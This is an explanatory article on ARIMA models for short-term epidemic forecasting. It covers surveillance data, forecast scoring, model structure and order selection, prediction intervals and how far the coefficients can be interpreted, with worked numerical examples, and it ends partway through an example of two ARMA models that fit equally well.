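# ARIMA models for short-term epidemic forecasting: strengths, interpretability, and the limits set by outliers and noise

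## Epidemic counts, forecasts and the two families of models

An autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) model predicts the next values in a series from recent values and recent forecast errors. Epidemiologists use such models to predict how many cases, hospital admissions or deaths an infectious disease will cause over the next few days or weeks. A laptop can fit one in seconds using only past counts, and the analyst does not need to know how the disease spreads. The method is popular largely because it does not require this knowledge, but leaving out the biology also causes some of its worst failures.

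### What a surveillance series records

Health agencies track a disease through surveillance series, which are daily or weekly counts of one kind of event in one place. None of the usual series counts infections. Symptoms appear some days after infection, a test or an emergency department visit may follow, and a small share of infected people enter hospital or die. CDC's *Rt*, a handbook chapter from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, distinguishes the biological delay (from infection to an event that someone could record) from the reporting delay (from that event to its arrival in the data). Many infections never reach the data, since a mild infection may not lead to a test and a positive home test may go unreported.

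As long as the surveillance system detects a steady share of infections, reported cases rise and fall with the epidemic, but in smaller numbers and with a delay. When that share changes, reported cases can change even if the number of infections does not. A shortage of tests, a change in clinical practice or a more severe variant can each shift the share quickly. Daily counts are also higher on weekdays than at weekends, for reasons that have little to do with transmission.

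Cases, admissions and deaths come from different points on this path. Scobie, Panaggio and colleagues (2023), in *Correlations and Timeliness of COVID-19 Surveillance Data Sources and Indicators*, measured the gaps in US data by shifting each series in time to find its best match with hospital admissions. Between April 2022 and March 2023, admissions trailed cases by one day and the percentage of emergency visits for COVID-19 by four. Deaths trailed admissions by eight days when counted by date of death, but by 21 days when aggregated as local authorities reported them. Record-keeping alone could therefore put 13 days between two counts of much the same deaths. In real time, all these lags would be at least this long, because the study used past data that had had time to fill in.

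The series also differ in how noisy they are. As a rough measure, Scobie and colleagues correlated each series with itself seven days earlier. The correlation was 0.92 for admissions and 0.90 for cases, but only 0.51 for aggregate death counts. An ARIMA model relies entirely on correlation between a series and its own past, so the choice of series matters a good deal. One series also cannot be converted into another at a fixed ratio. The estimated ratio of deaths to admissions fell from 0.17 in the period up to March 2022 to 0.07 in the following year, probably because immunity had built up, treatment had improved and the variants had changed.

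Forecasters have largely settled on predicting hospital admissions. CDC's *Behind the Model* explains this choice for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, through which the agency combines weekly forecasts from outside teams. Hospitals report admissions widely, admissions are numerous enough to model where deaths are sparse, and a hospital that expects a surge can add staff or postpone elective surgery.

### Forecasts, nowcasts and scenarios

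Lauer, Brown and Reich (2020), in *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health*, define a forecast as a quantitative statement, conditional on observed data, about an event, outcome or trend that has not yet been observed. Every forecast has a forecast origin, the last date whose data it uses, and a horizon, the time from that date to the date it predicts. Short-term epidemic forecasts have horizons of a few days to about four weeks. A useful forecast also includes a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the future count with a stated probability.

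Such ranges can be wide. On 4 December 2026, CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) predicted between 14,200 and 53,300 new US influenza admissions for the week ending 19 December. The upper figure was almost four times the lower, even though 43 modelling groups had contributed and the forecast looked only three weeks past the latest data, which ran to 28 November.

It makes sense to stop short-term forecasts at about four weeks because they rely on what CDC's *Overview* calls "chains of events already in motion". Many of the people who will enter hospital next week are already infected, but admissions two months from now depend on infections that have not happened yet, and on behaviour, vaccination and variants that nobody can predict from today's counts.

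Forecasts, nowcasts and scenario projections are easy to confuse on a chart because all three can appear as a line inside a shaded band. *Practical Modeling Concepts for Public Health*, the CDC's 2026 teaching series for health departments, separates them by the question each one answers. A nowcast, according to the CDC's *Nowcasts* (2026), estimates the current burden of disease from partial reports, using past reporting patterns to fill in what is missing. It works best when reporting delays are stable, which they often are not early in an outbreak. Lauer and colleagues count it as a special case of a forecast, since the final figure is still unknown even though the date has passed. The distinction matters because an ARIMA forecast that starts from incomplete recent counts extrapolates from a false decline.

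Scenario projections look months ahead and estimate what would happen under stated assumptions. CDC's *Scenario models* (2026) gives examples such as better or worse vaccine coverage, or a vaccine that matches the circulating variants more or less closely. The agency does not offer these projections as predictions. Unlike a forecast, a scenario projection can be tested against the outcome only if its assumptions came true. A plain ARIMA model cannot produce scenarios of this kind because its only input is past counts, with no variable for vaccination rates.

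### Statistical and mechanistic models

Statistical models, which include ARIMA, regression and most machine-learning methods, extrapolate patterns in the data without describing transmission. Mechanistic models start from how infection spreads and derive the counts from that. Lauer and colleagues describe the trade-off between the two. Statistical models assume that future incidence will follow past patterns, but an analyst can build one without understanding the disease. Mechanistic models can handle situations that have no precedent in the data, but they have many parameters that someone has to estimate or assume.

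The standard mechanistic example is the SIR model of Kermack and McKendrick, which divides a population of N people into susceptible, infectious and recovered groups. New infections occur at the rate β × S × I / N, where S and I are the numbers of susceptible and infectious people and β measures how readily contact spreads the disease. Infectious people recover at the rate γ × I. The reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects at a given time, is then (β/γ) × S/N. If β/γ equals 2, each early case infects two others. Once half the population has caught the disease, the reproduction number has fallen to 1 and the epidemic peaks. The model therefore predicts a peak even when the data so far show only growth. The accuracy of the predicted timing depends on the estimates of β, γ and S, and the simplest version also assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet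 everyone else.

The renewal equation asks for less. It sets new infections equal to the reproduction number times past infections, weighted by how infectious those people now are:

x(t) = R(t) × [g₁ x(t−1) + g₂ x(t−2) + …]

Here x(t) is the number of new infections on day t, R(t) is the reproduction number, and g₁, g₂ and so on are the probabilities that a person infects someone else one day, two days and so on after catching the disease. Suppose g₁, g₂ and g₃ are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and there were 100, 80 and 60 infections on the last three days, the most recent first. The weighted sum is 20 + 40 + 18 = 78. If R(t) is 1.5, the equation gives 117 infections today. nfidd's *R_t estimation and the renewal equation*, from an open course on epidemic forecasting, shows that the SIR model is a special case of this equation.

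The right-hand side resembles an autoregression because it is also a weighted sum of the series' own past. Here, though, the weights can come from contact tracing and household studies, and the multiplier in front has a meaning that epidemiologists can debate. The equation does not supply future values of R(t), so a forecaster needs another source for them. The course lets the logarithm of R(t) drift at random from day to day, a method borrowed from statistical modelling, and nfidd's *Introduction to the spectrum of forecasting models* calls such hybrids semi-mechanistic. The two families therefore overlap, and a mechanistic forecast a week or two ahead may rely on extrapolation about as much as an ARIMA forecast does.

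### How forecasters keep score

A close fit to past data is weak evidence that a model will forecast well, because a flexible enough model can reproduce almost any history. Forecasters therefore test with rolling forecast origins. They choose a past date, fit the model only to data up to that date, forecast the following weeks and record the errors. They then move the date forward and repeat the process through one or more seasons. Testing this way can change which model ranks best. In air-pollution forecasting, *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026) reports such a reversal among a machine-learning method, persistence (repeating the latest value) and SARIMA, which is an ARIMA model with extra terms for a repeating pattern.

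The naive baseline, the minimum any model should beat, forecasts that the latest value will persist and puts a range around it. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes the version used by FluSight, the CDC's influenza forecasting programme. It takes the previous week's admissions and adds noise from past one-week changes, using each change with both a plus and a minus sign so that the forecast has no trend in either direction.

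Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside the prediction intervals. If a forecaster's 80% intervals contain only 60% of outcomes, the forecaster was overconfident. But a forecaster can get high coverage just by making the intervals very wide. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) recommends a score that also penalizes width. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the interval score is the width, u − l, plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome fell outside. Lower scores are better.

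If a forecast gives an 80% interval of 80 to 120 admissions and 130 patients arrive, its interval score is 140. The width of the interval contributes 40 points. Each admission outside the interval adds 2/α points, which is 10 when α is 0.2, so the miss of 10 admissions adds 100. If 110 patients had arrived, the score would have been 40. A wider interval of 60 to 140 would score 80 in both cases, which is better when 130 arrive and worse when 110 do. The penalty for a miss grows with the confidence level, and each admission outside a 95% interval adds 40 points.

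The weighted interval score (WIS) combines the scores of several such intervals with the error of the median forecast. It multiplies each interval score by α/2 and the median's absolute error by 1/2, adds the results, and divides the sum by the number of intervals plus one half. With only the 80% interval above and a median of 100, the WIS is (0.5 × 30 + 0.1 × 140) / 1.5, or about 19 admissions. Forecast hubs use eleven intervals, from 10% to 98%. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasting from wastewater, calls the WIS the field's de facto standard and uses an ARIMA model as its baseline.

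The weighted interval score (WIS) penalises a single bad miss fairly lightly. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts, one centred on 60 and a narrower one centred on 80, when the outcome was 190. The WIS gives the better score to the forecast centred on 80 because it came closer. The logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome, ranks the other forecast higher because its wider spread gave 190 a slightly higher probability. They concede that the harsher logarithmic score may be the better choice where one misguided forecast would be very harmful.

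Frutos and colleagues scored three seasons of national influenza forecasts, comparing the naive baseline with the CDC's published ensemble, which is the median of the teams' forecasts.

| Season | WIS, baseline | WIS, ensemble | Coverage of 95% intervals, baseline | Coverage of 95% intervals, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 3,716 | 2,590 | 63.5% | 80.8% |
| 2023–24 | 2,454 | 1,804 | 84.9% | 90.7% |
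| 2024–25 | 5,025 | 2,828 | 71.4% | 91.7% |

The ensemble beat the baseline every time, but not every ensemble did. In 2022–23 Frutos and colleagues also tried three ensembles that weighted the teams' forecasts by recent performance. These scored between 6,018 and 9,301 nationally, far worse than the baseline, which repeats last week's number. The baseline's coverage is weak because influenza tends to rise for several weeks in a row and then fall for several, so a forecast with no trend misses on the same side again and again. A model that carries recent growth forward could reduce these errors.

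### From Box and Jenkins to influenza deaths

The statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins set out the ARIMA approach in a 1970 book on time-series analysis, and many medical papers still call it the Box–Jenkins method. Its best-known early use in disease surveillance came from the CDC. Choi and Thacker (1981), in *An evaluation of Influenza mortality surveillance, 1962–1979*, proposed replacing the agency's regression method with time-series forecasts of pneumonia and influenza deaths, which they found more accurate. Choi and Thacker (1982), in *Mortality during influenza epidemics in the United States, 1967-1978*, used time-series analysis to estimate excess deaths in eight epidemics.

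In 1981, Choi and Thacker forecast the number of deaths to expect without an influenza epidemic, so that they could subtract it from the actual number and attribute the excess to influenza. Their forecasts were therefore supposed to leave the epidemic out. By contrast, a health department that now fits an ARIMA model to hospital admissions wants to predict the surge.

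## How an ARIMA model turns past counts into a forecast

To predict a surge, a model has to carry recent growth forward. An ARIMA model does this with a short weighted sum that a reader can check by hand. Suppose a hospital network admitted 100, 130 and 165 influenza patients in the last three weeks. These counts are enough to calculate a forecast with an ARIMA(1,1,0) model, one of the simplest that lets growth persist.

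### Taking logs, and what to do with zeros

Admissions rose from 100 to 130 and then to 165, so the increase grew from 30 to 35 while the growth rate fell from 30% to 27%. Infections multiply, so the growth rate is usually the better guide. Taking the natural logarithm, z = ln y, turns equal percentage changes in y into equal steps in z. The three counts become 4.605, 4.868 and 5.106.

Logs also make the spread of the errors more even. An ARIMA model assumes that its innovations, the unpredictable parts of each new observation, have the same standard deviation σ throughout. A 10% surprise is 10 admissions in a quiet week and 1,000 at a large peak, but both are the same size on the log scale. The Box–Cox procedure can test the choice of a log by estimating the best power transformation from the data, where a value of 1 leaves the data unchanged and 0 means a logarithm. In *Forecasting Swiss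 ILI counts using forecast::auto.arima*, a worked example on Swiss reports of influenza-like illness, the estimate was −0.05, close to the value for a logarithm.

The logarithm of zero is undefined, which is a problem for small areas and for the weeks between seasons. Many analysts therefore add 1 to every count first. This hardly matters at 100 admissions, but it distorts small numbers. For example, a rise from 1 case to 2 becomes ln(3/2) = 0.41, when the true log growth is 0.69. A fourth root also compresses large values, and it works at zero. NFIDD's *Local hub playground*, a session of the epidemic forecasting course, fits an ARIMA(2,1,0) to US influenza data transformed this way. However, steps on the fourth-root scale don't correspond to fixed percentage changes, as steps on the log scale do.

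Negative counts also occur when an agency deletes duplicate records and enters the correction on a single day. Banholzer, Mellan and colleagues (2023, *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19*) found negative counts in daily data from six US states and replaced them with the previous day's value.

### Differencing

The next step replaces each value with its change from the previous one, w(t) = z(t) − z(t−1). On the log scale this change is the growth rate, which here is 0.262 and then 0.238.

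Differencing is needed because the autoregressive and moving-average parts of the model require a stationary series, meaning one whose statistical properties do not change over time. Admissions in an epidemic have no fixed level to return to. Their growth rate is closer to stationary, since it is positive in some weeks, negative in others, and rarely very large. In ARIMA(p,d,q), d is the number of times the analyst differences the series, and "integrated" refers to the reverse operation, adding the predicted changes back onto the last observed level.

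Differencing the logs twice gives the change in the growth rate. An ARIMA(0,2,0) on the logs assumes that the latest growth rate continues, so from 165 it predicts 209, 266 and 337 over three weeks. OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, advises using no more differences than are needed to make the series stationary, because extra differencing creates autocorrelation that was not in the data.

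### Autoregressive terms

An autoregressive term predicts the next growth rate from earlier ones. With one such term and no constant,

w(t) = φ w(t−1) + ε(t)

where ε(t) is the innovation. If φ is 0.6, next week's growth should be 60% of this week's, or 0.6 × 0.238 = 0.143. Since e^0.143 is 1.154, the forecast is 165 × 1.154, about 190 admissions.

The coefficient φ has to lie between −1 and 1 for the growth rate to be stationary. At φ = 0, the model forecasts no further growth and repeats the latest count, as the naive baseline does. When φ is near 1, growth declines very slowly. A negative φ makes the growth rate alternate, so a drop tends to follow a jump. Biological processes seldom cause this pattern from week to week, but late reports that spill into the next week can.

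With a second autoregressive term, the forecast can rise and fall in waves. According to OTexts, such a model produces cycles when φ₁² + 4φ₂ is below zero. With φ₁ = 1.2 and φ₂ = −0.5, and starting from the same three counts, the predicted growth rates are 0.155, 0.067, 0.003 and −0.030, so the forecast peaks near 206 in the third week and then declines.

### Moving-average terms

A moving-average term adds a share of the last forecast error:

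w(t) = ε(t) + θ ε(t−1)

The moving-average term in an ARIMA model uses past innovations to correct the next forecast. It can be confused with the seven-day moving averages that health agencies publish, which smooth past counts. Innovations can't be observed directly, so the software reconstructs them one at a time as the difference between each observation and what the model would have predicted for it.

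In epidemic data θ is often negative after differencing, so the next forecast reverses part of the last error. Suppose the forecast for this week was 150 admissions and 165 patients arrived. The error on the log scale is ln(165/150) = 0.095. With θ = −0.4, the model treats 40% of that error as temporary and subtracts it from this week's log count, which gives a forecast of 159 for next week.

This ARIMA(0,1,1) model is the same thing as simple exponential smoothing, a method that many planners know from stock control. The forecast is z(T) + θ e(T), where e(T) is the latest error, z(T) minus its old forecast. Rearranging gives

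new forecast = (1 + θ) × latest value + (−θ) × old forecast

which is exponential smoothing with weight α = 1 + θ on the latest value. OTexts states the same relation as θ = α − 1. With θ = −0.4, the latest week has a weight of 0.6, the week before 0.24, the one before that 0.096, and so on. The forecast is flat at every horizon. It is a sensible choice for a noisy series with no clear direction, and a poor one during a steep rise.

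### The full equation

Putting the parts together, with w now standing for the series after d differences:

w(t) = c + φ₁w(t−1) + … + φₚw(t−p) + ε(t) + θ₁ε(t−1) + … + θ_qε(t−q)

Papers usually print a compact version that uses the backshift operator B, defined by B z(t) = z(t−1):

(1 − φ₁B − … − φₚBᵖ)(1 − B)ᵈ z(t) = c + (1 + θ₁B + … + θ_qB^q) ε(t)

Some textbooks put minus signs in front of the θ terms, which reverses the sign of every moving-average coefficient they report.

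Together with d, the constant c determines the long-run forecast. OTexts lists the cases, which translate into counts as follows for a model fitted to logs.

| Differences (d) | Constant | Long-run forecast of z | Long-run forecast of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | goes to 0 | goes to 1 |
| 0 | included | goes to the mean of past z | goes to a typical past count |
| 1 | none | levels off | levels off |
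| 1 | included | straight line | steady percentage growth or decline |
| 2 | none | straight line | steady percentage growth or decline |

If an analyst fits the model in the fourth row to the rising half of a wave, c is positive and the forecast grows exponentially for as far ahead as it is extended. The R package fable reports c, while most other R functions report the mean growth rate μ, where c = μ(1 − φ₁ − … − φₚ). A mean growth of 0.05 a week with φ = 0.6 therefore appears as 0.02 in fable and 0.05 in most other R functions.

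### Seasonal terms

A plain ARIMA model would mistake each Monday's rebound in daily counts for growth. A SARIMA model avoids this with terms that reach back a whole period of m observations, with orders P, D and Q that mirror p, d and q:

(1 − φ₁B − …)(1 − Φ₁Bᵐ − …)(1 − B)ᵈ(1 − Bᵐ)ᴰ z(t) = c + (1 + θ₁B + …)(1 + Θ₁Bᵐ + …) ε(t)

The usual form for daily counts is SARIMA(1,0,1)(0,1,0) with period 7, which Banholzer and colleagues fitted to the log of daily COVID-19 incidence. The seasonal difference s(t) = z(t) − z(t−7) compares each day with the same weekday a week earlier, and the model is then

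s(t) = c + φ s(t−1) + ε(t) + θ ε(t−1)

Suppose there were 60 cases yesterday, a Sunday, compared with 50 the Sunday before, and 150 last Monday. With φ = 0.9, and ignoring the constant and the moving-average term, the forecast for today is 150 × (60/50)^0.9, or about 177. Forecast week-on-week growth fades as the horizon lengthens, until the forecast repeats the same seven-day pattern.

Yearly seasons, such as influenza's return each winter, are harder to model because a year does not contain a whole number of weeks and a seasonal term 52 weeks back needs several years of data to estimate. The Swiss example instead uses sine and cosine curves with a period of 52.18 weeks, plus an indicator for Christmas, and models what remains with the ARIMA part.

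### Choosing the orders

Box and Jenkins taught analysts to read p and q off two charts. The autocorrelation function (ACF) shows how strongly the series correlates with its own values one step earlier, two steps earlier and so on. The partial autocorrelation function (PACF) shows the same after removing the influence of the steps in between. If growth follows one autoregressive term with φ = 0.6, its autocorrelations fade as 0.6, 0.36, 0.22, while the partial autocorrelation is 0.6 at the first lag and about zero afterwards. With a single moving-average term, the ACF has one spike and the PACF fades. When the process contains both kinds of term, p and q are hard to read from the charts.

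They also need a fair amount of data. Correlations within ±1.96/√T of zero, where T is the number of observations, could easily be due to chance. That band is ±0.26 for 56 days of data and ±0.44 for 20 weekly counts, so with short series even substantial persistence can go undetected.

Most software chooses d with a unit-root test, which checks whether a series needs differencing. The KPSS (Kwiatkowski-Phillips-Schmidt-Shin) test starts from the assumption that the series is stationary. A small p-value is evidence against that, so the analyst differences the data and tests again.

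For p and q, the standard yardstick is the corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc). It rewards a close fit and charges for every estimated quantity. If L is the likelihood, meaning the probability of the observed data under the fitted model, and m the number of estimated quantities including σ², then

AICc = −2 ln L + 2m + 2m(m + 1)/(T − m − 1)

A lower AICc is better, and its correction term matters most for short series. *An Overview of Forecast Analysis with ARIMA Models during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ospina, Gondim and colleagues, 2023) compared nine candidate models on 60 days of Brazilian data, all with d = 2. ARIMA(2,2,1) had the lowest AICc, 766.4. Adding a second moving-average term improved the fit slightly but raised the AICc to 767.9, and the model with no autoregressive or moving-average terms scored 800.5. The gap between the top two is small enough that another week of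 data could reverse their order.

All nine candidates share the same d. Differencing changes the data used to compute the likelihood, so AICc values from models with different d are not comparable, and the analyst has to fix d before using AICc to choose among models.

The Hyndman–Khandakar algorithm automates this sequence. Two R functions implement versions of it, auto.arima in the forecast package and ARIMA in fable. As OTexts describes it for non-seasonal data, the algorithm runs as follows:

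1. Choose d, from 0 to 2, by repeated KPSS tests.
2. Fit four starting models: ARIMA(0,d,0), (1,d,0), (0,d,1) and (2,d,2), with a constant unless d is 2. If d is 0 or 1, also fit ARIMA(0,d,0) without a constant.
3. Keep the one with the lowest AICc.
4. Try its neighbours, raising or lowering p and q by one and adding or dropping the constant. Move as soon as one has a lower AICc.
5. Repeat step 4 until no neighbour does better.

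For seasonal data, the function must first decide whether to take a seasonal difference. The 2008 version used a formal test, but according to Hyndman's current documentation for *auto.arima*, the function now uses an estimate of how strong the seasonal pattern is. In fable, the default threshold for this estimate is 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. By default, fable also limits the sum of p, q, P and Q to 6 and the sum of the differences and the constant to 2, according to the R Documentation's *ARIMA* page.

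The search is quick because it skips most of the possible models, so it can miss the best one. OTexts shows this with annual exports from the Central African Republic. The default search chose ARIMA(2,1,2), which had the highest (worst) AICc of four candidates, while a fuller search found ARIMA(3,1,0). The four scores were nearly identical, so the choice made little difference in this case. Setting stepwise and approximation to FALSE makes the search more thorough, and the extra computing time is trivial for a single epidemic series.

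Analysts no longer need to write code for this. *StatModPredict* (Bleichrodt, Phan and colleagues, 2025) presents a free dashboard that runs auto.arima on an uploaded file of counts.

### Fitting the coefficients and checking what is left

Once the orders are fixed, the software estimates c, φ and θ by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed data most probable. For ARIMA models, this comes close to minimising the sum of squared one-step errors. In an ARIMA(1,1,0) without a constant, the least-squares estimate of φ is the sum of the products of each growth rate and the one before it, divided by the sum of the squared earlier growth rates. Three counts give only one pair of successive growth rates, so the values used here, φ = 0.6 and σ = 0.15, have to come from a longer record of the same disease. Programs can give slightly different estimates from the same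 data because they use different optimisation methods.

The residuals, which are the model's one-step errors on the data used to fit it, should then look like white noise, with no remaining pattern. The analyst plots their ACF and runs a Ljung–Box test, which combines the first ℓ autocorrelations into one statistic. A small p-value indicates that some predictable structure remains. The test should use ℓ − K degrees of freedom, where K is the number of autoregressive and moving-average coefficients. Leaving K at zero makes a bad model more likely to pass the test. A histogram of the residuals is also useful because the usual intervals assume a normal distribution.

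OTexts lists seven steps for ARIMA modelling, and the automatic search performs only the third to the fifth. The analyst still has to plot the data to look for unusual values, choose a transformation and check the residuals. Those are the steps that would reveal a reporting error in a surveillance series.

### Forecasting several weeks ahead

An ARIMA model predicts one step at a time. To forecast week two, it treats the week-one forecast as an observation and sets the unknown future innovations to zero. CANSSI Prairies' *Epi Forecasting Workshop 2025* (2025) contrasts this with methods that fit a separate equation for each horizon. Iterating requires only one set of coefficients for every week, but any fault in the one-step equation affects all later forecasts.

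Written in terms of z, the example model is

z(t) = 1.6 z(t−1) − 0.6 z(t−2) + ε(t)

For week one this gives 1.6 × 5.106 − 0.6 × 4.868 = 5.249, and e^5.249 is 190. The forecasts for weeks two and three are 207 and 218. The growth rates lead to the same result. Each week's rate is 0.6 times the previous week's, which gives 0.143, 0.086 and 0.051 for the first three weeks. The rates for all future weeks add up to 0.238 × 0.6/0.4 = 0.358, so the forecast levels off at 165 × e^0.358, or about 236 admissions.

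With φ between 0 and 1, predicted growth decays towards zero but never becomes negative, so the central forecast for a rising epidemic is always a plateau. The equation has no term for the shrinking pool of susceptible people that makes real epidemics decline. The model with two autoregressive terms did predict a peak, but only because its coefficients reflect how quickly growth reversed in earlier waves.

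The uncertainty comes from the innovations that the point forecast set to zero. Each one affects its own week and then, through the growth rate, every week that follows. The ψ-weights measure how much. Gu (2024), in *STAT 520 Forecasting*, a set of university lecture notes, works them out for an ARIMA(1,1,0) with φ = 0.8 by running the model's own recursion from ψ₀ = 1. With φ = 0.6 the rule is

ψⱼ = 1.6 ψⱼ₋₁ − 0.6 ψⱼ₋₂

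starting from ψ₀ = 1 and ψ₋₁ = 0, which gives 1, 1.6, 1.96, 2.176 and so on towards 2.5. A count 10% above its forecast therefore raises the eventual plateau by 1.1^2.5, or 27%. The model gives a faulty count exactly the same treatment.

The error of a forecast h weeks ahead is the sum of the h innovations in between, each multiplied by its weight:

error(h) = ε(T+h) + ψ₁ε(T+h−1) + … + ψₕ₋₁ε(T+1)

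Because the innovations are independent, their variances add:

variance(h) = σ²(1 + ψ₁² + … + ψ²ₕ₋₁)

In week one the standard deviation is σ, or 0.15. By week three it is 0.15 × √(1 + 2.56 + 3.84) = 0.408. The 95% interval on the log scale is the forecast plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, and exponentiating its ends gives an interval for the count.

| Weeks ahead | Predicted growth rate | Median forecast | Standard deviation of z | 95% interval |
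|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.143 | 190 | 0.150 | 142 to 255 |
| 2 | 0.086 | 207 | 0.283 | 119 to 361 |
| 3 | 0.051 | 218 | 0.408 | 98 to 486 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 225 | 0.523 | 81 to 627 |

By the third week the upper limit is about five times the lower. The interval extends 268 admissions above the median and 120 below it, because errors that are symmetric in logs are multiplicative in counts. For the same reason, 218 is the median of the forecast distribution, and the mean is e^(variance/2) times higher, about 237. The mean is the appropriate figure for a planner who wants expected admissions. The central forecast shows no downturn, but under the model there is about a one in four chance that admissions in week three fall below the current 165.

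How fast the interval widens depends mostly on d. If the series needs no differencing, the ψ-weights shrink toward zero and the width approaches a limit. If the series is differenced, the weights do not shrink to zero and the interval keeps widening, according to Florida State University's *Forecasting* notes. Persistent growth makes the interval much wider. For the exponential smoothing model with θ = −0.4, every ψ-weight after the first is 0.6, and the sum of squared weights at week three is 1.72, compared with 7.40 for the ARIMA(1,1,0).

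These intervals are wide, but they still tend to be too narrow. The formula accounts only for future innovations. OTexts notes that it ignores uncertainty about the coefficients and the choice of orders, and assumes that past patterns will continue. Hitchcock, in *STAT 520*, notes that plugging in estimated coefficients does little harm when the sample is large, but epidemic series are often short. With 40 weekly growth rates, the standard error of a φ near 0.6 is about 0.13, so values from 0.4 to 0.8 are all plausible. The example forecast levels off at 193 admissions if φ is 0.4 and at 428 if φ is 0.8. Banholzer and colleagues, who refitted their SARIMA model on windows of about two months, used Bayesian estimation, which averages the forecast over the plausible coefficients so that the interval includes that part of the uncertainty.

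## What the fitted coefficients do and do not explain

Researchers often choose ARIMA because they consider it easy to understand. Mole and Palaoag (2026), in *Exploratory data analysis and forecasting of dengue outbreaks in Pangasinan*, preferred it to a neural network for predicting monthly dengue cases in a Philippine province, citing its "interpretability, simplicity, and reliability". However, *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting* (2026) lists ARIMA as not interpretable in a table of forecasting methods.

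The two papers use "interpretable" differently. Mole and Palaoag wanted a method that non-technical staff could follow. In the table, only the three models that contain equations for transmission are marked as interpretable. ARIMA is interpretable in the sense that a reader can follow its arithmetic, but much less so if the word means that the coefficients describe the epidemic.

### Reading φ and θ

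In a model of log differences, φ measures how persistent growth is. The growth rate halves about every 1.4 weeks at φ = 0.6 and about every 6.6 weeks at φ = 0.9.

This reading holds only on the log scale. *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026) fits an ARIMA(1,1,0) to daily incidence without taking logs, so its φ is the share of yesterday's increase in cases that recurs today. For the hospital network with 100, 130 and 165 admissions, a φ of 0.6 on raw counts gives a forecast of 165 + 0.6 × 35 = 186, compared with 190 on the log scale. The same model order and φ can therefore mean different things in two papers, depending on whether each takes logs.

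When the model has no autoregressive term, −θ is the share of the latest forecast error that the next forecast leaves out as passing noise. With an autoregressive term, θ can't be interpreted this way on its own, because the lasting effect on the log count is (1 + θ)/(1 − φ) times the error. If φ = 0.6 and θ = −0.4, this multiplier is 1.5, so a count 10% above its forecast raises the eventual level by about 15%.

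A reader can also trace every forecast to particular past counts. Undoing the logs in the ARIMA(1,1,0) example gives

forecast = (this week's count)^1.6 × (last week's count)^−0.6

If this week's count were 10% higher, the forecast would be 16% higher. If last week's count were 10% higher, the forecast would be 6% lower. The forecast falls in the second case because a higher count last week makes recent growth look slower, not because extra infections last week prevent infections next week.

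### The renewal equation as an autoregression

The renewal equation is an autoregression whose coefficients do have a biological meaning. Bhatt, Ferguson and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Mechanistic Bayesian modeling of COVID-19 with Renewal Processes*, take them from the generation interval, the time between a person's infection and the infections that person causes. Multiplying out the equation gives

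x(t) = R(t)g₁ x(t−1) + R(t)g₂ x(t−2) + …

Each coefficient is the reproduction number times one generation-interval weight. The weights add up to 1, so the coefficients add up to the reproduction number.

*A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models* (Steyn, Parag and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the equation with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 over three days. With a reproduction number of 2, each case leads on average to 0.5 cases the next day, 1 the day after and 0.5 on the third day. The table applies these coefficients to recent daily counts of 100, 80 and 60 cases, and shows the effect of halving the reproduction number.

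| Days ago | Cases | Weight | Coefficient if R = 2 | Expected new cases if R = 2 | Expected new cases if R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 50 | 25 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 80 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 30 | 15 |
| Total | | 1.0 | 2.0 | 160 | 80 |

When transmission halves, all three coefficients halve and their proportions stay the same. *On the derivation of the renewal equation from an age-dependent branching process* (2020) justifies this by treating the timing of infection as a property of the pathogen, so that changes in transmission affect only R(t). *Risk Estimate under a Time-Varying Autoregressive Model for Data-Driven Reproduction Number Estimation* (2024) explains that standard time-series work mostly aims to predict the observations, whereas epidemiologists use the renewal equation to infer the coefficient that drives them, assuming the weights are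 known.

### How a fitted ARIMA loses this meaning

The sum of the coefficients in an autoregression fitted to case counts can be a poor estimate of the reproduction number. *Uncertainty on the Reproduction Ratio in the SIR Model* (2020) tested this estimate on simulated data by regressing new infections on those of the previous 7, 14 or 21 days. The estimates were too low and did not converge to the true value. With 21 lags, the method needs at least 43 days of data to produce an estimate.

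A typical ARIMA model is even further from the renewal equation, partly because of the differencing. Fitted to raw counts, an ARIMA(1,1,0) with φ = 0.6 predicts 1.6 times the latest count minus 0.6 times the count before it. Differencing once forces the weights on past values to sum to 1, whatever the value of φ. An analyst who read this sum as a reproduction number would therefore get 1 whether the epidemic was growing or shrinking.

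Logs cause a different problem because log differences are growth rates, and a growth rate alone does not determine the reproduction number. With the three weights above and a constant reproduction number of 2, cases eventually grow by about 44% a day. A disease that always passes from one person to the next after exactly one day would grow just as fast with a reproduction number of 1.44. The two diseases would produce the same log differences, so no ARIMA model of those differences could distinguish them.

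The software also fits one set of coefficients to the whole window, although the reproduction number may have moved from well above 1 to well below it in that time, so the coefficients combine several phases of the epidemic. A steady reporting delay does little harm while transmission is constant, because each day's infections are reported late in the same pattern. When transmission changes, the delay spreads the change over several days of reports, and this gradual response appears in the fitted φ as persistence. Part of φ may therefore reflect how quickly laboratories and hospitals send in their records.

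### Different coefficients, same fit

Even as a summary of the data, the coefficients are not always unique. Wheeler and Ionides (2023), in *Likelihood Based Inference for ARMA Models*, give two models for a series x with innovations ε:

x(t) = 0.333 x(t−1) + ε(t) + 0.667 ε(t−1)

x(t) = 0.833 x(t−1) − 0.167 x(t−2) + ε(t) + 0.167 ε(t−1) − 0.333 ε(t−2)
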